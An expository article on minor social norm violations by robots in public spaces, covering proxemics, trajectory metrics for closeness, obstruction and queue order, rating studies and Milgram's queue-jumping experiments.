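# Minor social norm violations by robots in public spaces: how they are detected, measured and judged

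## What counts as a minor norm violation by a robot

Delivery, cleaning and guide robots share pavements, corridors and elevators with people who did not choose to be near them. A minor norm violation by such a robot is a breach of people's shared expectations about behaviour in public that causes annoyance, delay or discomfort, but no injury or lasting loss. Roboticists mostly study these violations as part of social navigation, which is robot movement among people meant to respect their comfort and norms as well as avoid collisions.

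Suppose a delivery robot stops in a café doorway while it waits for an order, and customers have to squeeze past it. Or suppose a hotel robot enters an elevator ahead of a guest who was already waiting, or a cleaning robot in a station overtakes a traveller so closely that it brushes her sleeve. Each robot reached its goal and injured nobody, and its logs may show no fault. But each also mildly bothered or inconvenienced someone, who would say the robot should have behaved differently.

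At the end of August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots clogging a pavement. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the operator, Coco, said an error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, and it apologised for the inconvenience.

*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) sorts the errors in 201 videos of people dealing with robots into social norm violations and technical failures. Dropping an object while grasping it is a technical failure, because the robot chose a suitable action but carried it out badly. Asking a passer-by for directions again after she has already given them correctly is a norm violation, because the robot carried out an unsuitable action without error. According to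 the paper, norm violations often come from bad planning rather than bad execution. The Chicago cluster fits both categories, since a fault put the robots there and they filled the pavement. The cause hardly matters to the people on the pavement, so it makes more sense to define a violation by what happens to them.

The distinction between norms and safety is clearer, though the two sometimes overlap. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* (Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz, 2024) lists physical safety, perceived safety, natural-looking motion and compliance with social norms as separate requirements on a robot. It cites user studies in which a robot made people uncomfortable by breaking a convention, even though it followed the rules for perceived safety. The paper classes close passing under perceived safety, but close passing is also a norm violation, because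 people disapprove of someone who crowds them even when they feel no fear.

Light contact is a borderline case of a minor violation. Goffman's *Relations in Public* (1971) treats collision as a smaller worry on the sidewalk than on the road, because pedestrians can twist, duck and turn just before impact. A wheeled robot can't, so people may not tolerate light contact from it as they do from each other. Severity also depends on whom the robot affects. A robot parked on a kerb ramp is a nuisance to someone who can step around it, and possibly a danger to a wheelchair user who has to take the road instead.

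### Norms, bystanders and personal space

A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, which people uphold through approval and disapproval rather than law. The law can even forbid what a norm expects. The philosopher Lena Fiedler points out in *What's appropriate?!* that traffic rules allow autonomous robots to make sounds only as warnings, so a robot on the street may not legally greet anyone without a special permit.

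An injunctive norm is what people think one ought to do, and a descriptive norm is what people usually do. Commuters may agree that passengers should leave a train before others board, and still push in at rush hour. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) counts a behaviour as a norm only if enough members of a community demand it of each other and enough of them follow it. Lining up at the coffee counter is a norm, but putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because many people do it and nobody demands it of anyone.

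They write the definition as

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context, A the action, D an operator that prescribes or prohibits the action with force f, and P the extent to which the community obeys. D can run from −1 for the strongest prohibition through 0 for permission to +1 for the strongest prescription. For the hotel elevator, S might be the guests and staff, C the lobby with someone already waiting, and A the act of boarding ahead of that person. D_f would be negative and of middling strength, and P presumably high. The notation is useful mainly because it shows how many blanks a designer has to fill in before "the robot broke a norm" has a definite meaning.

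A bystander is someone who shares a space with a robot without having chosen to use it. Unlike a café customer who ordered a delivery, a bystander gets nothing in return for putting up with a robot in the doorway.

Personal space is the area around a person that others should not enter uninvited, and proxemics is the study of the distances that people keep from one another and from robots. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall gave the field its numbers. Hall (1966), in *The Hidden Dimension*, described four zones:

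| Zone | Distance | Typical use among people |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 to 0.45 m | embracing, touching, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | good friends and family |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.7 m | acquaintances |
| Public | beyond 3.7 m | public speaking |

Roboticists rely heavily on the two inner boundaries, which are less precise than their decimal values make them look. Hall studied a small group of upper-middle-class professionals from the eastern United States, and described only the distances people choose, excluding those a crowd forces on them. Later research, which Karwowski and colleagues review, replaced the circles with egg shapes, ellipses and lopsided outlines that change with walking speed.

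It is also unclear whether people apply the zones to robots at all. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a walk-along study of delivery robots on crowded city streets, found that people kept a distinct personal space from one another but often kept none from the robots. This finding is about how close people will go to a robot, and someone who happily walks up to one may still object when it drives up to her. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the zones apply to robots unchanged.

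### Closeness, obstruction and queue-cutting

A robot may commit a minor norm violation by brushing against someone's sleeve, blocking a doorway or taking someone else's turn. These actions are wrong for different reasons, and an observer needs different information to spot each of them.

A robot that comes too close enters an area that the traveller treats as her own, and she can object even if it neither delays her nor blocks her path. Detecting this requires the positions of the robot and the person, and preferably their speeds and the direction the person is facing. Karwowski and colleagues report that fast passes bother people more at short range, and that people dislike being approached from behind. A few seconds of overhead video would supply nearly all the information needed.

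A robot can block people's access to a place without coming close to them. A robot in a café doorway may stand two metres from the nearest customer, well outside her personal zone, so a measure based only on distance would not register the obstruction. Karwowski and colleagues use the term "affordance space" for an area that offers people some activity, such as the floor in front of a restaurant's menu stand. A robot can usually cross such an area without disturbing anyone, but people may not accept a robot that blocks it. Once somebody starts the activity, for instance when a gallery visitor stops to look at a painting, the floor between the visitor and the painting becomes an "activity space", and the robot should not even cross it.

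To judge whether a robot is obstructing people, an observer has to know what each patch of floor is for, how much width the robot leaves free, how long it stays and whether anyone wants to get through. A robot in the doorway of a locked building at night, for example, obstructs nobody. The robot's coordinates alone provide little of this information. Karwowski and colleagues consider it essential to map affordance spaces in advance for robots with a limited field of view.

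Queue-cutting breaks an order that people regard as fair. If an elevator has room for both, a hotel guest loses perhaps two seconds to the robot that cuts in front of her, but she may still object because it took her turn. To recognise the violation, an observer must remember who arrived when, distinguish people waiting for the elevator from people standing near it, and know which rule of order people follow in that building. People can see much of this at a glance. Smith's *Interaction in Public Places* describes video work from Paris and Manchester by the sociologists John Lee and Rod Watson, who noted that categories such as "next-in-line" and "back-of-queue" are important in how people organise public space. A robot that arrives late, or that treats pedestrians as moving dots, cannot use those categories.

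A single act can fall into more than one category. A robot that drives into a full elevator before the occupants have got out breaks the usual order, blocks the exit and crowds people. To identify which violation a complaint is about, it helps to ask what would satisfy the person complaining. If they only wanted the robot to stay half a metre further away, the complaint is about closeness. If they wanted the door clear, it is about obstruction. If they would still feel slighted with plenty of room and a clear door, because the robot went first, it is about the queue.

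### What "detecting" a violation means

Papers on this subject use the word "detect" for quite different achievements.

Sometimes an outside evaluator scores a recording. The evaluator can see the whole scene, rewind it and apply a written rule, which makes the scores easy to repeat. However, the rules vary from team to team. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* (Gao and Huang, 2022) reviewed 177 papers and found no standard protocol, so different groups' results are hard to compare.

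In other papers the robot has to detect its own breach, ideally while it can still back out or apologise. It has only its own sensors, which are mounted at its own height and have people and walls in the way. Its software can use the scene, such as a door or a waiting person, or the faces and movements of the people nearby. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023) sets out a framework in which the robot infers a failure from people's reactions to it. Because the reactions come after the breach, this approach can lead to an apology or a repair but cannot prevent the first offence.

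Bystanders also judge on the spot whether a robot has violated a norm. Their judgement has special standing because they are the ones annoyed, but it is hard to collect. The walk-along study describes delivery robots as "passively accommodated by people", and a step to one side can look much the same on video whether the person is indifferent, courteous or irritated. So silence from bystanders is weak evidence that a robot behaved well.

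These judgements can disagree about the same event. If a robot passes 0.4 m behind a man who is reading his phone and never looks up, an evaluator measuring distance records an intrusion into his intimate zone, but the man has nothing to report. At the hotel elevator, a robot may keep the correct distance throughout and still offend a guest. A claim that a system detects violations accurately therefore means little unless the reader knows whose judgement was treated as correct.

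### Why context decides

Strangers in a crowded elevator ordinarily stand half a metre apart, but in an empty hall, a stranger who walks up and stands that close is alarming, or at least very odd. The MIT Press Reader's *Proxemics 101* notes that few public encounters take place within intimate distance. When a packed elevator pushes people that close, they compensate in other ways. *On Doing Being a Stranger* (2005), a sociological study of elevator riding, describes how passengers display indifference to one another by making an effort to do nothing. A robot whose camera points at a passenger's face might break that convention even at a distance nobody would object to.

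Whether a robot's behaviour counts as a violation also depends on its task. Karwowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which seated people wanted a robot to stop about 0.5 m away when handing them things, close to or inside the intimate zone, so that they didn't have to stretch or stand up. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, suggest that a delivery robot should arguably keep further from people than a guide robot. They treat safety, comfort, politeness, compliance with norms and several other principles as quantities for the robot to optimise, with weights that depend on context. In their hospital example, a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor puts speed before politeness.

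A robot that always gives way may still be rude. Francis and colleagues point out that when every driver at a four-way intersection holds back, nobody moves. Similarly, a robot that hesitates at an elevator door while the guest also hesitates causes a delay. They suggest that the robot resolve this by proposing that the person enter first.

In a study by Malle and colleagues, norms about what to do were more specific to a place than norms about what not to do. The study showed 80 online participants pictures of eight settings, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Participants had up to 60 seconds per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. Among the ten most common answers of each type for each setting, 70 of the 80 prescriptions appeared in only one setting, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

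In a follow-up, 100 people judged whether norms applied to a pictured scene. More than nine in ten accepted prescriptions that belonged to the scene, and about half accepted prescriptions from other settings. The gap was much smaller for prohibitions, at roughly 80% against 70%. This hints that a short list of things never to do might carry over between places better than a list of things to do. The evidence is limited, because none of the eight settings was an elevator or a doorway and the questions were about people, not robots.

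### Whose norms should a robot follow?

The argument so far assumes that existing norms are the right standard. Malle and colleagues defend this assumption. They argue that no human community can exist without norms, and that robots that ignore them are unlikely to benefit people, may do damage and will not earn trust.

The strongest argument for judging robots by the community's own norms is that shared norms let people coordinate. Many norms of movement are justified only by the fact that everybody keeps them. Francis and colleagues give the example of driving on the left or the right, where neither side is better as long as everyone uses the same one. A robot that follows its own idea of how to use a corridor, even a better one, becomes unpredictable, and the people around it have to adjust. A robot that does not take its standard from the community will also take it from whoever programmed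 it, a person the pedestrians did not choose. The method that Malle and colleagues propose starts by asking community members which norms apply and builds a first set from their answers. People then correct the system's proposed actions in a game before any physical robot is used in the community.

Fiedler answers that wide acceptance does not make a norm just. Some accepted norms oppress minorities, and a robot that copies them helps preserve them. Fiedler sees no easy solution. One fixed set of manners reflects the group that chose it, even when the designers consult widely. Tailoring manners to each person risks stereotyping, as when a robot addresses elderly women in German but assumes that a person of colour speaks English.

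The strongest example for movement comes from outside robotics. Smith recounts the sociologist Elijah Anderson's work on the wariness that white Americans show towards Black men they do not know on the street. If that wariness leads them to leave more space when passing, a robot that learned its passing distances from recordings of those streets could learn to keep further away from Black pedestrians. It would match the descriptive norm and still insult the people it avoided.

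Asking people what they approve of, instead of copying what they do, removes only part of this difficulty, because people misjudge each other's approval. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students privately disliked the heavy drinking around them and wrongly believed they were alone. A community like this would confidently give a robot's designers the wrong answer. Norms also change. In 2020 the polite distance in much of Europe grew to about two metres within weeks, and a robot with the previous year's settings would have come too close to people.

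Fiedler admits that what makes a norm just is still an open question, and suggests either building values such as fairness, privacy and respect for people's agency into robots from the start, or judging a robot by whether it expands what people can do. Both approaches are still largely conceptual, as Fiedler also concedes, and neither specifies how far a robot should stay from people it passes.

The two camps disagree less about minor violations than their language suggests. Hardly anyone thinks it oppressive to wait one's turn for an elevator, and Fiedler's own examples concern forms of address more than movement. The main difficulty is deciding which community's demands count, the S in Malle and colleagues' formula. Their definition requires "a sufficient number" of members, and a small group can fall below that number.

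Local opinion can be a poor guide to whether a robot is obstructing people. Most people on a pavement may be content with a robot that leaves a 60 cm gap, and would say so in a survey, but a wheelchair user cannot get through. For queues and passing distances, local custom is a reasonable default as long as somebody checks that the robot applies it equally to everyone. For doors, ramps and pavements, the standard should be whether the people who most need the space can still use it, regardless of what the majority will tolerate.

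## Measuring violations from recorded movement

Most scores for how considerately a robot moves are calculated from recorded positions. A motion-capture system, a ceiling camera or the robot's own sensors record where the robot and each nearby person are several times a second, and a program reduces these positions to one number per run, which roboticists call a trajectory metric. Papers on social navigation routinely report several of these metrics because they take little computation and always give the same result for the same recording. Trajectory metrics measure closeness reasonably well, but they hardly capture a blocked doorway or a robot going out of turn. Even for closeness, they only partly match people's opinions.

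### From positions to a score

Suppose a tracking system records a robot and several pedestrians ten times a second for 20 seconds, which gives 200 time steps. At each step t, the program computes the distance from the robot to every person and keeps the smallest:

d(t) = minᵢ √[(x_r(t) − xᵢ(t))² + (y_r(t) − yᵢ(t))²]

Here (x_r, y_r) is the robot's position on the floor and (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the position of person i. The common distance measures are all summaries of these 200 values:

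- Minimum distance is the smallest d(t) in the run.
- Average minimum distance is the mean of d(t) over the run.
- The share of time in a zone is the fraction of steps at which d(t) lies between the zone's limits, usually Hall's.
- Personal space compliance is the fraction of steps at which d(t) is 0.5 m or more.

Suppose a robot travels at 0.8 m/s along a straight line that passes 0.6 m from a person standing still. Its path crosses her personal zone, a circle of radius 1.2 m around her. Half of the stretch inside the circle is √(1.2² − 0.6²) ≈ 1.04 m, so the robot covers about 2.08 m there in 2.6 seconds. It therefore spends 13% of a 20-second run in her personal zone. The minimum distance is 0.6 m, the time in her intimate zone is zero, and personal space compliance is 100%.

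Whether this pass counts as a violation depends on the distance threshold, which varies between papers. *SONG* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that navigate by camera, and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) both use the 0.5 m limit. *Beyond Isolation* (2026), another navigation benchmark, counts every step under 1.2 m as a violation of personal space.

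Metric names are no more reliable than thresholds. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) uses "social compliance" for the share of time the robot spends too close to people, so a high value is bad. A compliance of 3% is therefore very good in this paper but would be very bad in one where higher values are better.

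| Source | Name of the measure | What it counts | Better score | Robot passing at 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | personal space compliance | steps at 0.5 m or more | high | 100% |
| *Beyond Isolation* | Social Intrusion Index | steps under 1.2 m | low | 13% |
| Soualhi and colleagues | social compliance | time within 0.45 m | low | 0% |

The percentage also depends on the length of the run. If the same robot drives on through an empty corridor until the run lasts a minute, its 2.6 seconds in the woman's zone fall from 13% of the run to about 4%, though her experience is the same. A robot that passes her twice as fast spends half as long in her zone, even though fast passes at short range bother people more.

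Programs also measure distance differently, some between the centres of the robot and the person and others between their edges. If the robot and the person are each half a metre wide, 0.6 m between centres leaves a gap of only 10 cm, which most people would call a near miss.

A fixed limit of 0.5 m also counts a distance of 0.49 m as a violation but not one of 0.51 m. Gao and Huang describe a smoother alternative, the collision index, which rises along a bell-shaped curve as the robot approaches and takes its value from the person the robot crowds most.

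A robot that fails at its task can score higher on distance measures than one that succeeds. Huang and colleagues had four navigation programs and five people with keyboards steer a simulated robot past pedestrians who followed fixed paths and never reacted. On the easy episodes, the human drivers reached the goal 95.5% of the time, with a personal space compliance of 90.8%. A program called NavDP reached the goal in 12.5% of episodes and hit a pedestrian in 47.5%, yet its compliance was 96.9%.

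Soualhi and colleagues explain that failed runs are often shorter and end abruptly in a crash, which distorts the distance statistics. They therefore compute their social metrics on successful runs only. This removes the distortion, but it also excludes every run in which the robot hit someone, and the remaining runs may be the easy ones. When they restricted how far and how widely the robot could sense, some of the weaker versions succeeded less often but kept larger minimum distances. They suspect that those robots had met thinner crowds rather than behaved better.

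### Social work

Distance alone does not distinguish a robot heading straight for someone from one driving away. Social work tries to include speed and direction. It comes from the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995 to describe how pedestrians move. In the model, imaginary forces steer each person i:

dvᵢ/dt = fᵢ(goal) + fᵢ(obstacles) + Σⱼ fᵢⱼ(social)

The left side of the equation is the change in the person's velocity. One force pulls her towards her destination, another pushes her away from walls and objects, and every other person j adds a further push. These forces are a way of calculating how much each person would have to adjust to the others, not something people feel.

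Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, define the social work of a run as

SW = W_r + Σᵢ W_p,i

W_r is the sum of the sizes of the social force and the obstacle force on the robot along its whole trajectory. W_p,i is the summed size of the social force that the robot exerts on pedestrian i, counted within 5 m. The Σ adds up W_p,i over all pedestrians. Lower totals are supposedly better.

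Suppose that at one time step the model calculates a force of 0.3 on the robot from a pedestrian, 0.1 on the robot from a wall, and 0.3 on the pedestrian from the robot. That step adds 0.7 to the total. Because the total includes forces from walls, a robot that stays close to the wall of an empty corridor accumulates "social" work even though it meets nobody.

Long runs accumulate more social work than short ones, so many papers divide it by the run's duration or number of steps. *Navigating the Crowd* (2026), which presents a new planner, reports social work per step and average minimum distance. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for real service robots, includes social work per second among its six measures of social compliance, but notes that the choice of metrics is still an open research problem.

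### Doorways and queues

A robot that stands in a doorway for 20 seconds can stop anyone from getting through and still score well on distance measures. If its minimum distance from people is 1.5 m, it spends no time in anyone's intimate or personal zone, its personal space compliance is 100%, and its intrusion score is 0% even with the strict limit of 1.2 m. It equals or beats the robot that passed at 0.6 m on each of these measures.

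Social work would not help much here, because the modelled forces it adds up weaken with distance, and people who wait politely at 1.5 m keep the total low. Stalled time, the time a robot spends at or near a standstill, would be 20 seconds, but it would be the same if the robot had parked out of the way in an alcove.

The field's own guidelines, by Francis and colleagues, give "no collision / obstruction" as the ideal outcome when a robot and a person meet at a narrow doorway. Yet their recommended metrics include four collision counts and no measure of obstruction. The nearest substitute is aggregated time, which is how long a chosen group of cooperating agents takes to reach their goals. It would rise if people had to wait at the door, but calculating it requires a record of where they wanted to go.

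A measure of obstruction would have to log the doorway's free width at each moment, the width each person needs and who is trying to get through. One could then add up the time that people lose:

O = Σᵢ ∫ wᵢ(t) · bᵢ(t) dt

where wᵢ(t) is 1 while person i wants to pass and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ(t) is 1 while the free gap is too narrow for that person. If one customer waits for the full 20 seconds and another for 8, the robot has cost them 28 person-seconds. A gap of 60 cm would give b = 0 for most customers and b = 1 for a wheelchair user, so the measure would not average her away. It would still miss anyone who saw the blocked door from afar and gave up, unless the recording reached back far enough to show them turning round.

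Researchers already collect some of the necessary data on the people who encounter robots. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) records how many goals per second people reach while sharing a constrained space with a robot, along with their unnecessary turning and their acceleration. If café customers collected fewer orders per minute with the robot present than without it, the difference would show that the robot obstructed them, regardless of the distances between them. Gao and Huang describe a shopping-mall study in which passers-by reported whether the encounter had been free from obstruction and whether they could keep their preferred speed.

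Queue order needs a log of events more than a record of positions. Let aᵢ be the time at which person i starts waiting for the elevator and eᵢ the time at which she enters it, with a_r and e_r for the robot. The number of people the robot pushed past is then

Q = number of people i with aᵢ < a_r and eᵢ > e_r

If a guest started waiting at 5 seconds and entered at 32, and the robot arrived at 12 and entered at 30, Q is 1 because the robot entered before one guest who had been waiting longer. The counting is easy, but a person or a program must first identify who was waiting and exclude any guest who waved the robot ahead.

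*Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) mentions the norm of letting passengers out of an elevator before entering, but only in a closing list of further considerations, and gives no formula for measuring it. Gao and Huang consider measuring such norms one of the field's key challenges.

### Do the scores agree with people?

Trepella and colleagues compared eleven trajectory metrics with human ratings. They sent a small wheeled robot through a 4 by 5 m laboratory area, where a motion-capture system tracked it and up to three people. Across eight scenarios, the robot met someone head-on, overtook someone, crossed the paths of two or three people (in three variants), took a blind U-turn, crossed a room of standing and walking people, and dealt with a curious person who followed it and got in its way. The team ran each scenario three times, for 24 runs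 in total, using different controller settings and expecting the third to be the most considerate.

Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France then watched overhead animations of the runs and rated them from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. In all eight scenarios, the ratings differed between the three settings by more than chance would explain.

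The eleven metrics were time to goal, path length, total change of heading, average speed, social work, social work per second, average minimum distance, and the share of time spent in each of Hall's four zones. To compare them with the ratings, Trepella and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the 24 runs into two groups, once by the ratings and once by the metrics. If the metrics capture what people care about, the two groupings should match.

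The adjusted Rand index measures how closely the two groupings agree. It counts how many of the 276 pairs of runs are together in both groupings or separate in both, then corrects for the matches that random sorting would produce. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0.

The index was −0.04 with all eleven metrics and 0.54 with the best subset, which consisted of average speed, social work per second, time in the intimate zone, time in the personal zone and average minimum distance. If the two groups were about equal in size, 0.54 means that about 21 of the 24 runs landed in the matching group, and −0.04 means that about 13 did, hardly better than chance.

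The individual metrics that best tracked the ratings were average minimum distance, time in the intimate zone, time in the social zone, time to goal and average speed. The distance measures correlated with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight, while speed correlated only with foresight. Time to goal was the only metric that tracked smoothness. Total change of heading did not, although it ought to reflect smoothness. Path length was of little use, and Trepella and colleagues found social work too noisy to be a reliable measure of social quality.

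The figure of 0.54 is less reliable than the ranking of single metrics. Trepella and colleagues tried all 2,047 (2¹¹ − 1) combinations of the eleven metrics and chose the best one using the same 24 runs they used to score it. If each combination had sorted the runs by independent coin tosses, the chance that at least one would match the ratings on 21 or more runs would be roughly 43%. The real combinations share most of their metrics, so they amount to far fewer independent tries and a fluke is less likely than that. How much less likely is unclear without testing the best combination on new runs. It is also a little suspicious that this combination includes social work per second, given how poorly social work did alone.

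The low figure may be partly an artefact too. The team rescaled each metric within its scenario, so that the best of the three runs always got a 1, but divided the ratings by 5. If raters disliked all three runs of a scenario, its ratings would all be low, but the best run on each metric would still get a 1. The rescaling also means that the winning combination can only compare the three runs of a scenario with each other, and cannot establish whether a single run was acceptable.

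The raters were never in a room with the robot. They watched shapes moving on a screen, seen from above, and could not hear a motor approaching from behind. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and argue that animations focus attention on speed and distance. But that focus is also a reason to expect ratings of animations to favour metrics of speed and distance.

Researchers can instead ask people for ratings during the encounter. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) uses ratings from people who followed a robot through a virtual-reality warehouse. The simulation paused at random moments so that they could rate how competent the robot was and how clear its intentions were. These raters encountered the robot themselves, but because they were following it, they were its users rather than bystanders.

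This evidence supports measuring distance and not relying on the social work metric alone to call a robot considerate. The experiment does not cover obstruction or queue-cutting, since no scenario had a queue and none of the eleven metrics measures access to a doorway.

### Learning a score from ratings

Researchers can train a model to predict how raters would score a whole run, instead of choosing among formulas. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected 4,427 trajectories, 182 from real robots and the rest from simulators. They made more versions by removing walls. Raters saw each run from above, along with a sentence about the robot's task, and moved a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1).

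Forty-nine people took part, but Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped control questions, answered repeated questions inconsistently, or differed too much from the average opinion. This left 22 raters and 4,402 scored trajectories.

The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a run step by step and keeps a running summary of it. At each step it receives the robot's position and speed, the distances to the nearest person, object and wall, and flags for collisions and for intrusions at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m. A language model supplies the context. It uses the task description to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, variables such as the task's urgency and the distance the robot should keep from people.

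On the test set of 211 trajectories, the model's predictions differed from the raters' scores by 0.16 on average and had a correlation of 0.80 with them. The usual formulas had much weaker correlations with the scores: −0.42 for the largest number of people within 0.4 m of the robot at any one time, 0.37 for reaching the goal, and 0.05 for total change of heading. Minimum distance to people had almost no linear correlation with the scores (0.01), but its rank correlation was 0.40.

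This is a big improvement, and the model also responds sensibly to context. For a robot looking for a fire extinguisher, it gives a slow approach a score near zero and tolerates closer passes. For a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus, it penalises high speed. However, retraining the model without the inputs for collisions, intrusions or success raised the average error to about 0.19, while retraining it without urgency raised the error only to 0.162. The score depends mainly on traditional measures, which the network combines better than any single formula does.

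An average error of 0.16 is tolerable for ranking two navigation programs over hundreds of runs, but it is large for judging minor violations, because a fair pass and a slightly rude one may differ by no more than that. A correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation in scores unexplained, though some of that is presumably disagreement among the raters. On the control questions, which many people had rated, the model's scores differed from the average rating by only 0.053.

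Filtering raters makes the data cleaner, but the resulting standard reflects fewer people's views. If a wheelchair user had objected to runs that everyone else found fine, the procedure could have removed her as an outlier. The researchers also split the data by trajectory rather than by rater, so they tested how well the model predicts ratings of new runs but not ratings by new people.

The model lacks much the same information as the formulas. Its inputs include the distance to the nearest wall, but nothing that identifies a gap in the wall as a doorway or records who arrived first. All the tasks consist of going to a point in an indoor area 6 to 10 m across. More ratings of the same kind would reduce the error but would not train the model to judge behavior around elevators.

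### Which side gave way

People are good at avoiding robots, which can hide a robot's poor navigation. Francis and colleagues relay reports of robots that had no collisions around their developers but then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, reproduced the problem in a simulation. They placed a robot and a simulated person 20 m apart and gave each the other's starting point as a goal. Each could either swerve early or carry straight on. They then computed ten common metrics for all four combinations. Leaving out the one in which both carry straight on and collide, the results include:

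| Measure | Only the person swerves | Only the robot swerves | Both swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clearing distance | 1.18 m | 1.18 m | 1.54 m |
| Share of time in personal space | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| Minimum time to collision | 3.63 s | 3.63 s | 4.79 s |
| Robot's maximum jerk | 0 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Conflict intensity (new) | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.89 |
| Responsibility, robot / person (new) | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

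Minimum time to collision is the shortest time in which the robot and the person would hit each other if both kept their current velocity, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The distance and collision measures are the same whether the robot or the person does all the avoiding, because the distance between them is the same from either side. The smoothness measures do differ, but they favour a robot that doesn't give way, since one that continues straight at a constant speed has no jerk and so scores as smoother than one that moves aside.

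Wenzel and Probst propose two replacements, which start from a prediction. If r is the position of one party relative to the other and v their relative velocity, then the distance at their closest point, should both carry on unchanged, is

pDCE = |r × v| / |v|

The conflict potential compares this distance with the radii of the two parties, s_robot and s_person:

CP = max(0, 1 − pDCE / (s_robot + s_person))

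CP is 1 when the two are on course to collide dead centre and 0 when they would just miss each other. Integrating CP over time gives the conflict intensity, I = ∫ CP(t) dt, which is lower when one of them swerves early.

To measure responsibility, the program calculates at each step how much higher the conflict potential (CP) would have been if one party had kept its previous velocity, and credits that party with the difference. It then adds up each party's credits and divides the total by the CP at the start. Suppose the robot and the person each have a radius of 0.3 m and are heading straight for each other, so that CP is 1. If the person veers until the predicted gap is 0.3 m, CP falls to 0.5 and she is credited with 0.5. If she veers by as much again, CP reaches 0, which brings her total to 1 and leaves the robot's at 0.

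The responsibility score is the only one of these measures that captures the complaint "it made me jump out of the way". The evidence for it so far consists of idealised simulated encounters between two parties, plus a right-angle crossing in which one party slowed down, the other veered, and both received almost equal credit. No human rater has confirmed that a low score goes with annoyance. The score also needs a map as much as the distance measures do, because a robot in a doorway scores 0 when a customer has to turn away, which seems right, but so does a robot parked sensibly against a wall when someone walks round it. It may also miss a robot that enters an elevator ahead of a guest, since the two may never be on a collision course.

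### What the published guidelines recommend

Francis and colleagues, whose guidelines appeared in *Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in February 2025, found no convincing way to show that one social metric is strictly better than another. They therefore advise using several kinds of evidence in sequence.

Developers should first compute the standard trajectory metrics in simulation, to reject bad navigation programs before testing a robot around people. Where learned metrics exist, developers can use them to refine the robot's behaviour. Once the robot is reliable, researchers should survey people with validated questionnaires. Francis and colleagues report that many in the field treat such ratings as the gold standard, especially from people who experienced the encounter directly, while others object that surveys are expensive and hard to get right. Francis and colleagues hold that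 only human reactions, or metrics learned from them, can establish how social a robot's behaviour is.

Using metrics before surveys makes sense for closeness, where an easily computed metric filters out the worst robots and people judge the rest. The metrics don't filter out any robots for violations at doorways or in queues, so only the survey can detect these, and only if the researchers include a doorway or a queue in the test.

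Two of the recommendations take almost no effort and would clear up much of the confusion over thresholds. Francis and colleagues ask researchers to choose limits, such as 0.5 m, to suit the setting and to state them whenever they report a score. They also ask for histograms alongside averages, because an average minimum distance of 1.2 m over a hundred runs can include a few runs in which the robot brushed against someone.

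## Experiments on who goes first at elevators, queues and doorways

Researchers can learn little about queues and doorways from movement data, so several teams have staged experiments. They had a robot take someone's turn or give up its own, then asked people what they thought of it. The answers are easier to judge when compared with what people do when another person pushes in, which psychologists measured long before delivery robots existed.

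### When a person pushes in

In the spring of 1978, graduate students of the psychologist Stanley Milgram cut into 129 queues at ticket counters, betting shops and other places around New York. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (2008), each intruder stepped between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, and faced forward. The intruder left after a minute, or sooner if someone told them off.

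People objected to a lone intruder in 54% of queues and to a pair of intruders in 91%. Milgram counted dirty looks as objections, so in almost half of the queues with one intruder, nobody even gave a dirty look. Someone responded physically in 10% of all the queues. Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues (2014) report in *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* that a tap on the shoulder was enough to count as a physical response, so PsyBlog's description of these responses as ejections is too narrow.

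They also reproduce Milgram's counts by place in line. With one intruder, the person directly behind objected in 36% of queues and the next person back in 14%. Nobody further back objected, though they lost just as much time. The person immediately ahead of the intruder objected in 23% of queues despite losing nothing.

With two intruders, the share of people directly behind who objected rose to 87%, but the number of intruders was probably not the only cause. According to *Revisiting Milgram's 1978 "Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines" Experiment*, a re-analysis that draws on Milgram's archive, 18 of the 23 two-intruder trials took place at the Grand Central ticket counter, where people had trains to catch. The one-intruder trials were spread over eight places, and 10 of the 22 were in queues where less was at stake. The 36% figure is therefore the better comparison for a single robot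 in an office lobby.

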